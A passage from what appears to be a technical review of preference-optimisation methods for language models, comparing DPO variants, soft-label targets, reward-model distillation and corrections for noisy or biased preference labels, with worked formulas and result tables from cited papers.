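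The constraint can also be useful. Suppose people prefer the longer answer on a fifth of pairs and are evenly divided on the rest. Under conservative DPO, the evenly divided pairs are evidence that length usually doesn't matter, and they limit any general shift towards longer answers. Geometric DPO discards them and trains only on the pairs where the longer answer won.

A developer can combine a target with a weight. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) multiplies each pair's cross-entropy loss by a positive weight. It proves that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the weights change the course of training but not the final model, provided a pair's weight is the same whichever response wins. The strength-weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* doesn't meet this condition, because a strong vote for A can count for more than a weak vote for B on the same pair. Its weights therefore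 change the final probabilities.

Recent methods also use a language model to rate how firmly training should enforce each preference. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which generalises DPO by treating each pair separately, tries three prompts. In one, the model acts as an auditor who penalises debatable labels. In another, it rates how much a model could learn from the pair. In the third, it gives a low rating when the differences are minor or ambiguous. None of these descriptions requires the rating to equal a share of voters, so it is better suited to being a weight than a target.

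*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a 2025 method by Tao and Li, who trained a small model on human preference labels, used it to label new pairs, and aligned a larger model on those labels with DPO. The larger model sometimes matched or beat one trained on human labels. The 2026 paper argues that the small model's confidence is also worth using.

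### Copying a reward model's margins

A developer who has a reward model doesn't need to convert its scores into probabilities. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the language model to reproduce the reward model's margin directly. For each pair, the loss is

(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − h)²,

which is lowest when h equals the reward model's margin. If that margin is 0.85, the final odds are the same as under conservative DPO with p̂ = 0.7.

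The two losses differ in which errors they correct first. Suppose the reward model's margin is 6.9 and the language model's is 4.6, so the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.99. Conservative DPO pushes the margin up in proportion to the difference in probabilities, which is only 0.009. The squared loss pushes in proportion to the difference in margins, which is 2.3. That is a stronger push than it gives a pair with a margin of zero and a target probability of 0.85, where the difference is about 1.7. The squared loss therefore gives a lot of weight to matching the exact size of large margins, which human votes determine least precisely.

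With distillation, nobody has to label the pairs used to train the language model, so a developer can generate as many as needed and score them once, before training. The reward model can also be larger than the language model. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the reward is correct and the pairs cover all possible prompts and responses, the loss has the same solution as maximising reward with the KL penalty. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Two other 2024 papers arrived at the same loss, one by Mao and colleagues and one by Gao and colleagues, whose REBEL algorithm uses it in online training.

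To test distillation on biased data, the researchers trained a reward model on human preferences between Reddit summaries and used it to relabel every pair. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 per cent. They also used the reward model to score the trained models' summaries.

Distillation scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO when the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer. This was the harder case because the model that gave the scores tended to favour longer summaries. An ensemble of five reward models generally did best in this case, while a single reward model did best when longer summaries won in more than 60 per cent of pairs.

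The researchers trained the ensemble's members on subsets of the data that differed in how often the longer response won, so they already knew which bias to correct. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training gave no gain. A developer who doesn't know what bias the data contains might therefore benefit less from using an ensemble.

On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, without an added bias, the gain over DPO was small. A Gemini judge preferred the distilled model's answers to the starting model's 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for DPO. In a direct comparison, distillation and DPO each won 48.2 per cent of the time. The ensemble beat DPO by 49.7 to 46.9 per cent, but it would take at least about 5,000 test prompts for that gap to exceed two standard errors.

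### The 2024 experiments

The claim that soft labels lead to better answers comes from experiments with geometric averaging. The researchers used PaLM 2-L's probabilities as soft targets for PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model in the same family. For ordinary DPO, they labelled whichever response had the higher probability as the winner. All the methods therefore learned from PaLM 2-L's preferences, but ordinary DPO did not use the strength of each preference.

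On the original datasets, PaLM 2-L's estimates clustered above 0.95 and, for the Reddit summaries and the Helpfulness data, also between 0.50 and 0.55. To get more moderate probabilities, the researchers paired each original winner with a new response from PaLM 2-L. They also built about 60,000 pairs from Plasma Plan, a dataset of plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. Each pair has one plan by a person and one by PaLM 2-L. The "Skewed" version drops pairs with estimates of 0.8 or more. The "Stairs" version covers estimates from 0.65 to 0.9 and has more pairs at the lower end.

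The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each trained model's answer to one written by PaLM 2-L itself, in per cent.

| Training data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
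| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

Geometric DPO beat ordinary DPO on every dataset, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. It also beat ordinary DPO on Plasma Plan with the open models Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B. On average, the judge's probability that the trained model's plan was better rose only from 63.9 to 64.8 per cent on Plasma Plan. The paper reports that the improvements are statistically significant across test prompts, but each model was trained only once, so the test doesn't cover chance differences between training runs. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, a very slight change to the soft targets moved the win rate by 8 points.

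Experiments with IPO more clearly separate the use of the estimate p̂ as a weight from its use in setting the target. Geometric IPO keeps the same target for every pair and multiplies the loss by (2p̂ − 1)², so p̂ acts only as a weight. Soft IPO instead uses p̂ to set the target. On Plasma Plan, geometric IPO won 58.7 per cent of comparisons, against 56.2 for ordinary IPO and 55.2 for soft IPO. Geometric IPO did best on all six datasets, though the researchers also gave it a lower β. Soft IPO beat ordinary IPO on two datasets and lost on four.

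The researchers also conclude that data with more moderate probabilities produce better models, but the rebuilt datasets differ from the originals in their responses as well as their probabilities. On the Harmless data, replacing the original pairs with the rebuilt ones raised geometric DPO's score from 67.9 to 77.7 per cent, and that of DPO with hard labels almost as much, from 66.5 to 75.4. On the Reddit data, both methods did worse with the rebuilt pairs. The new responses therefore probably account for most of these changes.

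PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, wrote one response in each rebuilt pair, wrote the answers the trained models had to beat, helped choose which saved version of each model to test, and gave the final verdicts. A method that matched PaLM 2-L's preferences more closely would therefore win even if people didn't share them. In a check on 861 pairs of plans, human verdicts agreed with PaLM 2-L's 81.3 per cent of the time, which suggests that its choices are reasonable. But neither the check nor the training used human vote shares, so the experiments can't show whether a probability of 0.7 from PaLM 2-L means that 70 per cent of people would prefer that response.

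### Why the better predictor wrote worse plans

Conservative DPO did much worse than DPO on Plasma Plan, although it was better at predicting preferences. The researchers used each model's margin to infer which plan it preferred, then compared that with PaLM 2-L's choice. All three methods predicted well when one plan came from a person and the other from PaLM 2-L, as in training. DPO's accuracy was 94.0 per cent on these pairs, but it fell to 61.6 per cent when PaLM 2-L's plans were paired with GPT-4's, and to 66.3 per cent when they were paired with GPT-3.5's. Conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy across the three sets. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so this result doesn't show that conservative DPO's probabilities were calibrated.

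The researchers blame a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. Their models generated text by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. They argue that a model can fit the preference data accurately even if its most likely output has a low reward.

Their example is a toy problem with 100 actions and a reward that rises linearly across them. The 500,000 training examples cluster around actions 20 and 70. The researchers fitted a reward r with each loss, then multiplied each action's frequency in the data by e^r to get the final policy. The policy from conservative DPO closely followed the data, and its most likely action had a low reward. DPO and geometric DPO put more probability on high-reward actions.

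This result depends on how strongly the policy has to stay near the data. Multiplying by e^r corresponds to β = 1. Suppose the reference model writes the long answer about the sky nine times as often as the short one, and conservative DPO has learned the correct margin of 0.85 in favour of the short one.

| β | Factor from the reward | Final odds of short against long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
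| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 530 |

The predicted preference is 0.7 in every row. If these were the only two answers, always choosing the more likely one would give the long answer in the first two rows and the short one in the last two. In the toy problem, therefore, β = 1 restrained the policy too much for its purpose, which can happen even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, for DPO, if every preference probability is strictly between 0 and 1, lowering β towards zero moves the optimal model towards always giving the response with the highest reward.

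The theory in *Soft Preference Optimization* supports the same conclusion. Its loss compares the model's own probabilities for the two responses, and the reference model appears only in a separate penalty. Without that penalty, and with enough data, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the response's reward and the developer chooses α. For the sky-blue pair, the odds of A are 7 to 3 at α = 1 and 49 to 9 at α = 0.5. As α approaches zero, the probability of the highest-reward response approaches 1. That response is the most likely one at every α, so fitting preferences accurately doesn't by itself make a bad response the most likely one.

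DPO probably succeeded in the toy problem because the labels exaggerated the margins, which has the same effect as lowering β. The better action was presumably always labeled as preferred, so the labels had the same bias as majority labels. Single random votes don't have this bias, so DPO's advantage over conservative DPO in these experiments may not hold on human datasets with one vote per pair.

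The toy problem is also a poor match for the Plasma Plan experiment, where conservative DPO used β = 0.1. At that setting, its optimum for a pair with p̂ = 0.7 already multiplies the odds by 4,800. The paper compares several values of β for DPO and geometric DPO, and finds the best results at 0.1 and 0.3, but it reports no such comparison for conservative DPO. A lower β might have narrowed the gap.

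The paper suggests another explanation, which fits the experiments better. DPO widened the margin between the two responses while lowering the probability of both, and conservative DPO lowered these probabilities less. The researchers think lowering both helps in open-ended tasks because it moves the model towards answers better than either response in the data.

Fisch and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a defect. They prove that when every response appears in only one pair, a model can reach the lowest possible DPO loss while almost never writing any of the preferred responses. In a simplified model that ignores word order, the probability moves to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. A finite margin doesn't fully prevent this, because A and B can both become unlikely while the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.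 They therefore also test a penalty for giving low probability to responses that the reference model would write.

Both accounts could be right at different points in training, if a limited shift away from the data improves answers and a larger one ruins them. The win rates may also depend on how the plans were judged. The researchers prompted PaLM 2-L, the judge, to look for complete and informative plans. For the goal "grab other dirty laundry", the plan from conservative DPO had 3 steps, the one from DPO had 6 and the one from geometric DPO had 7. For accepting an online survey task, the plans had 6, 8 and 11 steps. The researchers selected these examples, and there are only two, but the plan lengths follow the same order as the win rates, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for longer plans.

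Conservative DPO lost in some tests, but with the original response pairs it was about level with DPO, with win rates of 83.7 per cent against DPO's 84.8 on the Helpful data and 66.5 per cent for both on Harmless. When the researchers trained one model on both datasets, whose preferences can conflict, conservative DPO beat DPO by 1.2 and 2.1 points. Cho and colleagues' vote-based targets, which use the same cross-entropy loss, also did better than DPO.

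### Tests with human vote shares

Much of the recent evidence on training with real human vote shares comes from classifiers. Singh and colleagues argue that the training target should match the form of the model's output. A classifier outputs a distribution over categories, so they recommend the distribution of votes as its target. The argument also applies well to a reward model, which has to predict how people will vote. It is weaker for a chatbot, because users see a single answer and predicted vote shares help only if they improve that answer.

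Soft labels can have drawbacks even for classifiers. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, models trained on soft labels matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. They also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did, and they were poor at identifying which comments were contested, with an AUROC only 0.01 to 0.08 above that of a simple word-frequency baseline. If the same happened in preference training, a model could become too cautious on clear pairs while barely improving on unclear ones.

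Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions between photographs, and their classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance, but the shuffling also mismatched photographs with their correct categories. A similar control for preference training could isolate the value of the probabilities by keeping the preferred response in each pair and shuffling only the values of p̂. If geometric DPO worked as well with shuffled values, its advantage would come from the general change in the size of the updates, which doesn't require estimating a probability for each pair.

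## What errors in the estimates do to the trained model

Any affordable way to estimate a preference probability leaves errors. The best small judge in Li and colleagues' experiments was typically off by about 0.25, even when predicting the votes of the model it had been trained to predict. Errors of that size can leave a language model's answers unchanged or reverse them, depending on which pairs they affect and whether similar pairs have the same error.

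### From a wrong probability to a different answer

The target margin changes with the estimate at a rate of 1/(p̂(1 − p̂)), which is 4 at p̂ = 0.5, 21 at 0.95 and 101 at 0.99. Raising an estimate from 0.50 to 0.54 therefore adds only 0.16 to the target margin, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65. Because DPO divides the margin by β, even a moderate error can change the odds greatly. On an isolated pair with β = 0.1, estimating 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7 multiplies the ideal odds by about 220.

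But users see answers rather than odds, so the last two columns of the table show how often the trained model would write A if it always wrote either A or B. The table assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often.

| True p | Estimate | Change in target margin | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A with true p | Share of A with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.16 | 5 | 50% | 83% |
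| 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 1/55 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.54 | 220 | 99.98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | +1.65 | 15 million | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The error in the last row changes the odds the most, but nobody would notice it because the model writes A almost every time with either target. Errors in targets near one half change which answer users get. The range of targets where such errors matter also depends on the reference model. If that model wrote B a thousand times as often as A, a target of 0.7 would make the trained model write A 83 per cent of the time, and a target of 0.8 would raise this to 99.9 per cent.

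These effects are smaller in practice, partly because developers usually stop training before each pair reaches its target. At a margin of zero, a target of 0.8 produces a gradient only 1.5 times as large as a target of 0.7. If training stops at a margin of 0.15, when the correct target would have given 0.10, the odds are wrong by a factor of 1.65 rather than 220.

Pairs also share the model's parameters. If a model can't distinguish between 1,000 similar pairs, it learns one probability for all of them, the average of their targets. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the estimates are off by 0.25 in random directions. The average is typically off by only 0.008, which changes the ideal odds by a factor of about 1.5. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, the average is also 0.1 too high, and the ideal odds change by a factor of 220 however many pairs there are.

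Whether random errors in the estimates cancel out depends on the loss. If half the estimates are 0.45 and half are 0.95, training with cross-entropy gives the correct probability of 0.7. But if a developer converts each estimate to a margin and trains with a squared error, as in distillation from a reward model, the model learns the average margin, 1.37. That corresponds to a probability of 0.80, so the random errors have biased the result upward.

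An error in the estimate for one pair can also affect the model's predictions for pairs that nobody compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study this effect in the Bradley–Terry model and in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several responses. They find that small changes in some preference probabilities, especially those close to 0 or 1, can greatly change others.

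Suppose people prefer each of two polite refusals, A and C, to an insulting one, B, with probability 0.99. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they are evenly divided between A and C. If the estimate for C against B is 0.04 too low, at 0.95, the implied probability that people prefer A to C rises from 0.50 to 0.84. If both true probabilities were 0.70, the same error would raise it only to 0.55. Direct comparisons between A and C would reduce this error, but most preference datasets don't compare every response with every other.

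### Random flips and shared biases

Suppose annotators click the wrong button with probability ε, whatever the responses say. The probability that the recorded label favours A is then

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p(1 − 2ε) + ε.

This moves every probability towards one half, but the same response still has the higher probability as long as ε is below 0.5. The table shows the effect when ε is 0.2.

| True probability | Probability in the recorded labels | True margin | Margin with flips | Remaining share of the margin |
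|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

The pairs remain in the same order from closest to clearest, so a developer can partly correct for the errors by lowering β. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.058 would restore the ideal odds for a pair with p = 0.7, but the targets for the clearest pairs would still be too low.

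Errors that depend on the content of the responses can change how the trained model ranks them, including which one it ranks first. A judge might, for example, add 1 to the margin of whichever response is longer. For the sky-blue pair, the short answer's true margin of 0.85 would become −0.15, so the judge's estimate for it would be 0.46 instead of 0.70. With β = 0.1 and equal odds at the start, the ideal model would write the long answer 4.6 times as often as the short one, although 70 per cent of people prefer the short one. The same reversal would occur for every pair where the shorter response has a true probability between 0.50 and 0.73. The model could also learn to favour longer answers in general, and so write them even for prompts unlike any in the training data.

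### How win rates fall as labels get worse

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, warn that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower a model's win rate by 30 points. This warning applies only to very noisy data, but later papers, including *RE-PO*, repeat it without mentioning that limit.

Gao and colleagues trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. A smaller model, T5-Large, generated eight responses to each prompt, which made four pairs. They labelled the pairs, reversed a chosen share of the labels, and trained T5-Large on them with DPO at β = 0.5. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the original model's. They repeated each experiment five to ten times, on Reddit summaries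 and on Anthropic's Helpful dialogues.

Below 30 per cent noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The drop of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40 per cent noise. Even with 45 per cent noise, the trained model beat the original more than half the time. With 50 per cent noise, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

The flip formula helps explain this pattern. Random flips multiply the difference between p and one half by 1 − 2ε. Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 removes a fifth of this difference, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 removes half of what remains, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 removes the rest.

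Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label error. They reversed labels at random, added random errors to the reward scores before choosing the winner, or drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probability after dividing the reward margin by a temperature. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm. None of them favours a particular kind of response, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a bias towards long answers.

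Some of the reported label noise could be ordinary disagreement. Labels drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities at a temperature of 1 are single votes from exactly the probabilities that the reward model implies, so they are unbiased targets. Gao and colleagues still count a label as noisy whenever it favours the response that the reward model scores lower. Interpolating between their settings gives a noise rate of about 21 per cent for the summaries and 29 per cent for the dialogues at this temperature. Their estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of preference pairs are noisy may therefore include many sincere votes on close pairs.

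A larger β didn't reduce the damage, and a higher dropout rate, which disables more of the network at random during training, made the results worse. Removing close pairs helped against the two kinds of error that concentrate on them, even when it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which affect clear and close pairs equally. However, the researchers identified close pairs using the reward model that defined the truth, and no developer has such a model.

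Errors that depend on the content of a pair can do much more harm. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) chose which labels to reverse using a formula based on features of each pair. Response length explained most of the variation in the flip probabilities. They trained Pythia-1B on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with a large gap in quality between the two responses. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels this way lowered the win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model from 87 to 34 per cent.

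This is far more than the loss of less than 10 points in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the kind of error. But this kind of error plausibly does more harm, because every label in the selected region was wrong, with no correct ones there to offset them.

The trained model still gave the better response a higher implicit reward on 93.5 per cent of the unaltered test pairs. A developer who checked only how well the model ranks existing responses would have missed most of the damage.

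The results on UltraFeedback are less consistent. DPO's win rate with Pythia-1B fell from 67 to 56 per cent as the share of reversed labels rose to 20 per cent, then recovered to 64 per cent when the share reached 40 per cent, although accuracy on test pairs kept falling. With larger models, raising the share from 20 to 40 per cent lowered DPO's win rate from 62.9 to 56.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent for Mistral-7B. Even these models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may respond differently.

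### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, the loss can undo its average effect. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO, whose loss for a recorded label is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for its reverse]/(1 − 2ε).

The average of this loss over the possible flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. The loss has the form of a soft-target loss with a target of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1. Conservative DPO uses 1 − ε, so the two methods move the target in opposite directions. The table shows what a model learns under each loss from many similar pairs with a true probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2.

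| Loss | Target for the recorded winner | Learned probability | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Label flips move the average label towards one half, and conservative DPO moves it further. Robust DPO recovers the true probability, but only because the errors in its individual targets cancel across pairs. On a single pair that the model can memorise, the robust loss falls without limit as the margin grows, even if the label is wrong. It therefore lacks the finite optimum that soft targets otherwise provide.

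Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with d parameters trained on n pairs, the error in the learned parameters is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Keeping this bound the same takes 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.2 as with perfect labels, and 25 times as many at 0.4.

The theory behind robust DPO assumes a known flip rate, but in practice the researchers tune it by cross-validation. A wrong value can do more harm than making no correction. If 70 per cent of people sincerely prefer the short answer about the sky and a developer assumes a flip rate of 0.3, the corrected probability is (0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 1. Robust DPO would then treat all the minority's preferences as annotation errors and raise the margin without limit.

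Robust DPO did better than both DPO and conservative DPO in tests with simulated flips, on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. It had no advantage over DPO in the experiments in *RE-PO* on data without added flips. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.1 per cent with Mistral-7B, compared with 28.5 for DPO, and 37.3 per cent with Llama-3-8B, compared with 40.8.

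### Training against the worst plausible probability

A developer may have a probability for each pair but not trust it completely. For this case, Kim and colleagues propose DPO-PRO, which allows the true probability to lie anywhere in the range

q ± √(ρq(1 − q)),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here q is the estimate and the developer chooses ρ. At each step, training uses whichever end of the range gives the higher loss. If the model currently favours A, that is the end least favourable to A.

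With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the range runs from 0.555 to 0.845. Once the margin favours A, the target is 0.555, so the ideal margin is 0.22 instead of the 0.85 that a target of 0.7 would give. At β = 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of 9 instead of 4,800. When q is between 0.35 and 0.65, the range includes one half, so the ideal margin is zero.

The formula matches the standard error of a vote share, √(q(1 − q)/m), with ρ in place of 1/m. Setting ρ to 0.1 therefore allows for one standard error with ten votes. An error of 0.25 when q is 0.7 would be more realistic for a model judge, and allowing for it would require a ρ of about 0.3.

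DPO-PRO also has the same problem as the standard error when votes are unanimous. When q is 0 or 1, the range has zero width, so with hard labels the method is identical to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing hard labels with values such as 0.95 and 0.05, but this gives every pair the same uncertainty.

To test the method, the researchers treated Bradley–Terry probabilities from a reward model as the true preferences and mixed each probability p with 1 − p. A mixing rate of 0.3 turns 0.9 into 0.66. At 0.6, it turns 0.9 into 0.42, so the training data favour the worse response on every pair. They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and compared its answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent. Dr. DPO is an earlier worst-case method.

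| Method | Reward model, no mixing | Reward model, 0.3 | Reward model, 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, no mixing | GPT-4o-mini, 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

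With the reward model as the judge, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat DPO-PRO at a noise level of 0.3, although the paper states that DPO-PRO wins at every level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO won only at 0.6. At that level, any method that learns less from the data should do better, because the labels favour the wrong responses. The results therefore support DPO-PRO as a way to limit damage from very bad labels, but they don't show that caution helps when the estimates are only moderately wrong.

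Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a public health programme whose workers can make only a limited number of phone calls. For each pair in this dataset, they sampled a model judge's preference ten times. DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent of comparisons without mixing and 63.9 per cent with a mixing rate of 0.3, while DPO fell from 55.0 to 45.0 per cent. Robustness could explain why DPO-PRO would decline less than DPO, but not why its win rate would rise by 29 points on worse data. Chance may account for a large part of these differences.

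In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) apply a worst-case approach to hard labels. If a label could be wrong with probability up to ρ, the worst-case target is 1 − ρ whenever the model agrees with the label, as in conservative DPO. Their method also prepares the model for changes in the prompts and in the mix of user groups. They point out that robust DPO and Dr. DPO address only errors in the preference data, so better estimates of p wouldn't make those methods robust to new kinds of prompts.

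### Inferring which labels are wrong

Instead of choosing a flip rate in advance, a developer can estimate it during training. *RE-PO* does this with the expectation–maximisation procedure that Dawid and Skene used for annotators, with the language model's own predictions in place of overlapping votes. Let p now stand for the model's current probability that the recorded winner is better, and η for the annotator's reliability, which is one minus the flip rate. The probability that the label is correct is

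w = pη/(pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training uses w as the soft target for that label, then updates the annotator's reliability η towards the average w of their labels. At the start of training, the model's probability p for the recorded winner is close to 0.5, so w is close to η, as in label smoothing. With η = 0.9, w rises to 0.99 if p is 0.95 and falls to 0.32 if p is 0.05.

Xu and colleagues use a different loss, −log((1 − 2ε)p + ε), and estimate ε for each pair from its features. They call the method flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO. For the same flip rate, its push on the margin equals that of *RE-PO* with the DPO loss, since with ε = 1 − η both are

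(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)/((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

The methods differ mainly in that one estimates a flip rate for each annotator and the other estimates one for each pair. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the recorded winner when ε is 0.2.

| Model's probability for the recorded winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | RE-PO and FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
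| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

DPO updates the model most strongly on labels that contradict it, and robust DPO updates it even more strongly on them. With the inferred corrections, such labels have little effect. *RE-PO* says that training on a low-confidence label reverses direction, but this happens only if the estimated flip rate exceeds one half. Below that rate, the update still favours the recorded winner, but weakly.

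These corrections work only if the model's judgement is good enough to identify mistakes. *RE-PO* proves that its procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true ones. It acknowledges that the procedure might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, so it starts with models that have already learned to follow instructions and sets the initial reliability to 0.9.

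Their main experiments add no simulated flips to the preference labels. For the UltraFeedback prompts, they had no annotator identities, so they estimated a single reliability for the whole dataset. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 40.8 to 44.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B. For MultiPref, they used a separate reliability for each human annotator, and the win rate rose from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

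The seven-point gain for Mistral is probably too optimistic. The win rate was only 30.9 to 31.4 per cent with other initial reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.99, and 30.1 to 33.4 per cent with other speeds for updating the reliability. The researchers used the best setting for the main result, and they compared the settings on the same benchmark. Still, every setting beat ordinary DPO's 28.5 per cent, so a gain of 2 to 5 points seems more realistic.

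The MultiPref results are the best evidence that this kind of correction helps with real human labels. They don't show whether the down-weighted labels were mistakes or minority tastes, and an automatic judge whose ratings match the majority's might score a model higher for ignoring the minority.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO mainly on the simulated flips described above. The table shows win rates for Pythia-1B on HH Golden, in per cent.

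| Labels reversed | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 88.7 |
| 10% | 34.1 | 57.0 | 82.8 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 30.0 | 62.3 | 53.6 | 82.9 |
| 30% | 21.1 | 37.8 | 58.1 | 87.7 |
| 40% | 26.9 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 78.6 |

FA-DPO kept most of its win rate as more labels were reversed, unlike the other methods. But the test suited it unusually well, because the simulated flips depended largely on response length and FA-DPO's correction used length to find them. Its predictions explained 87 per cent of the variation in the true flip probabilities. Human mistakes may be much harder to predict from length.

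Without added label flips, FA-DPO gained 1.7 points over DPO on HH Golden and lost 0.2 points on UltraFeedback. With 1,000 test prompts, chance alone produces differences of that size. The experiments therefore show that the method can undo a simulated pattern of errors, but they don't show that the original preference datasets contain errors it can find.

The results also depend on the model learning the general preference before it learns the mistakes. In FA-DPO, a warm-up phase fits the flip model first, using what the language model has learned early in training. With 20 per cent of labels reversed on HH Golden, skipping this phase lowered the win rate by 6 to 30 points, depending on how often training alternated between the two models.

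The methods require different information, and most of their evidence comes from simulated errors.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Source of the errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | One flip rate for the whole dataset | Simulated random flips |
| DPO-PRO | A probability for each pair and the allowed error ρ | Simulated mixing of each probability with its reverse |
| RE-PO | An initial reliability, a good starting model and, for separate rates, annotator identities | Original labels, including human ones; simulated flips to check the estimated reliabilities |
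| FA-DPO | Features of each pair that predict flips | Simulated flips that depend on those features |

### Biases that look like preferences

FA-DPO can in principle correct a region of the data where most labels are wrong, because it allows flip rates above one half. But the labels alone can't show that they are wrong. The formula (1 − 2ε)p + ε gives the same value if we replace the flip rate ε with 1 − ε and the true preference probability p with 1 − p. A group of pairs where 90 per cent of the labels favour the long answer could reflect a real preference with few mistakes or the opposite preference with many mistakes. The method has to rely on patterns in the rest of the data to choose between these explanations.

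If a length bias affects the whole dataset, the language model learns to prefer long answers, and RE-PO would then assign low confidence to the correct labels that favour short ones. DPO-PRO would reduce the margins but couldn't correct the preference in pairs where the estimates rank the wrong answer higher.

Human votes can reveal such a bias, but an ordinary calibration check may miss it. When the imaginary judge that adds 1 to the longer response's margin gives a response a probability of 0.7, the true probability is 0.46 if that response is the longer one and 0.86 if it is the shorter one. With equal numbers of both cases, people would choose the response 66 per cent of the time, close to the judge's 70 per cent, so the judge would look almost calibrated.

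The bias becomes obvious if the developer analyses the two kinds of pair separately. With 50 votes on each kind, the expected gap of 0.40 would be more than four times its standard error. The corresponding margins are −0.15 and 1.85, and half the difference between them, 1, is the amount to subtract from the longer response's margin before training. The developer has to suspect length to make this comparison, and would need a separate one for every other feature that might bias the judge, such as formatting or a confident tone.

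## When annotators are divided into groups

Even the exact share of people who prefer each response can be a poor training target if the votes come from groups with firm and opposite tastes, because a reward model that gives each response one score can't represent each group's preferences.

### Two groups and one score

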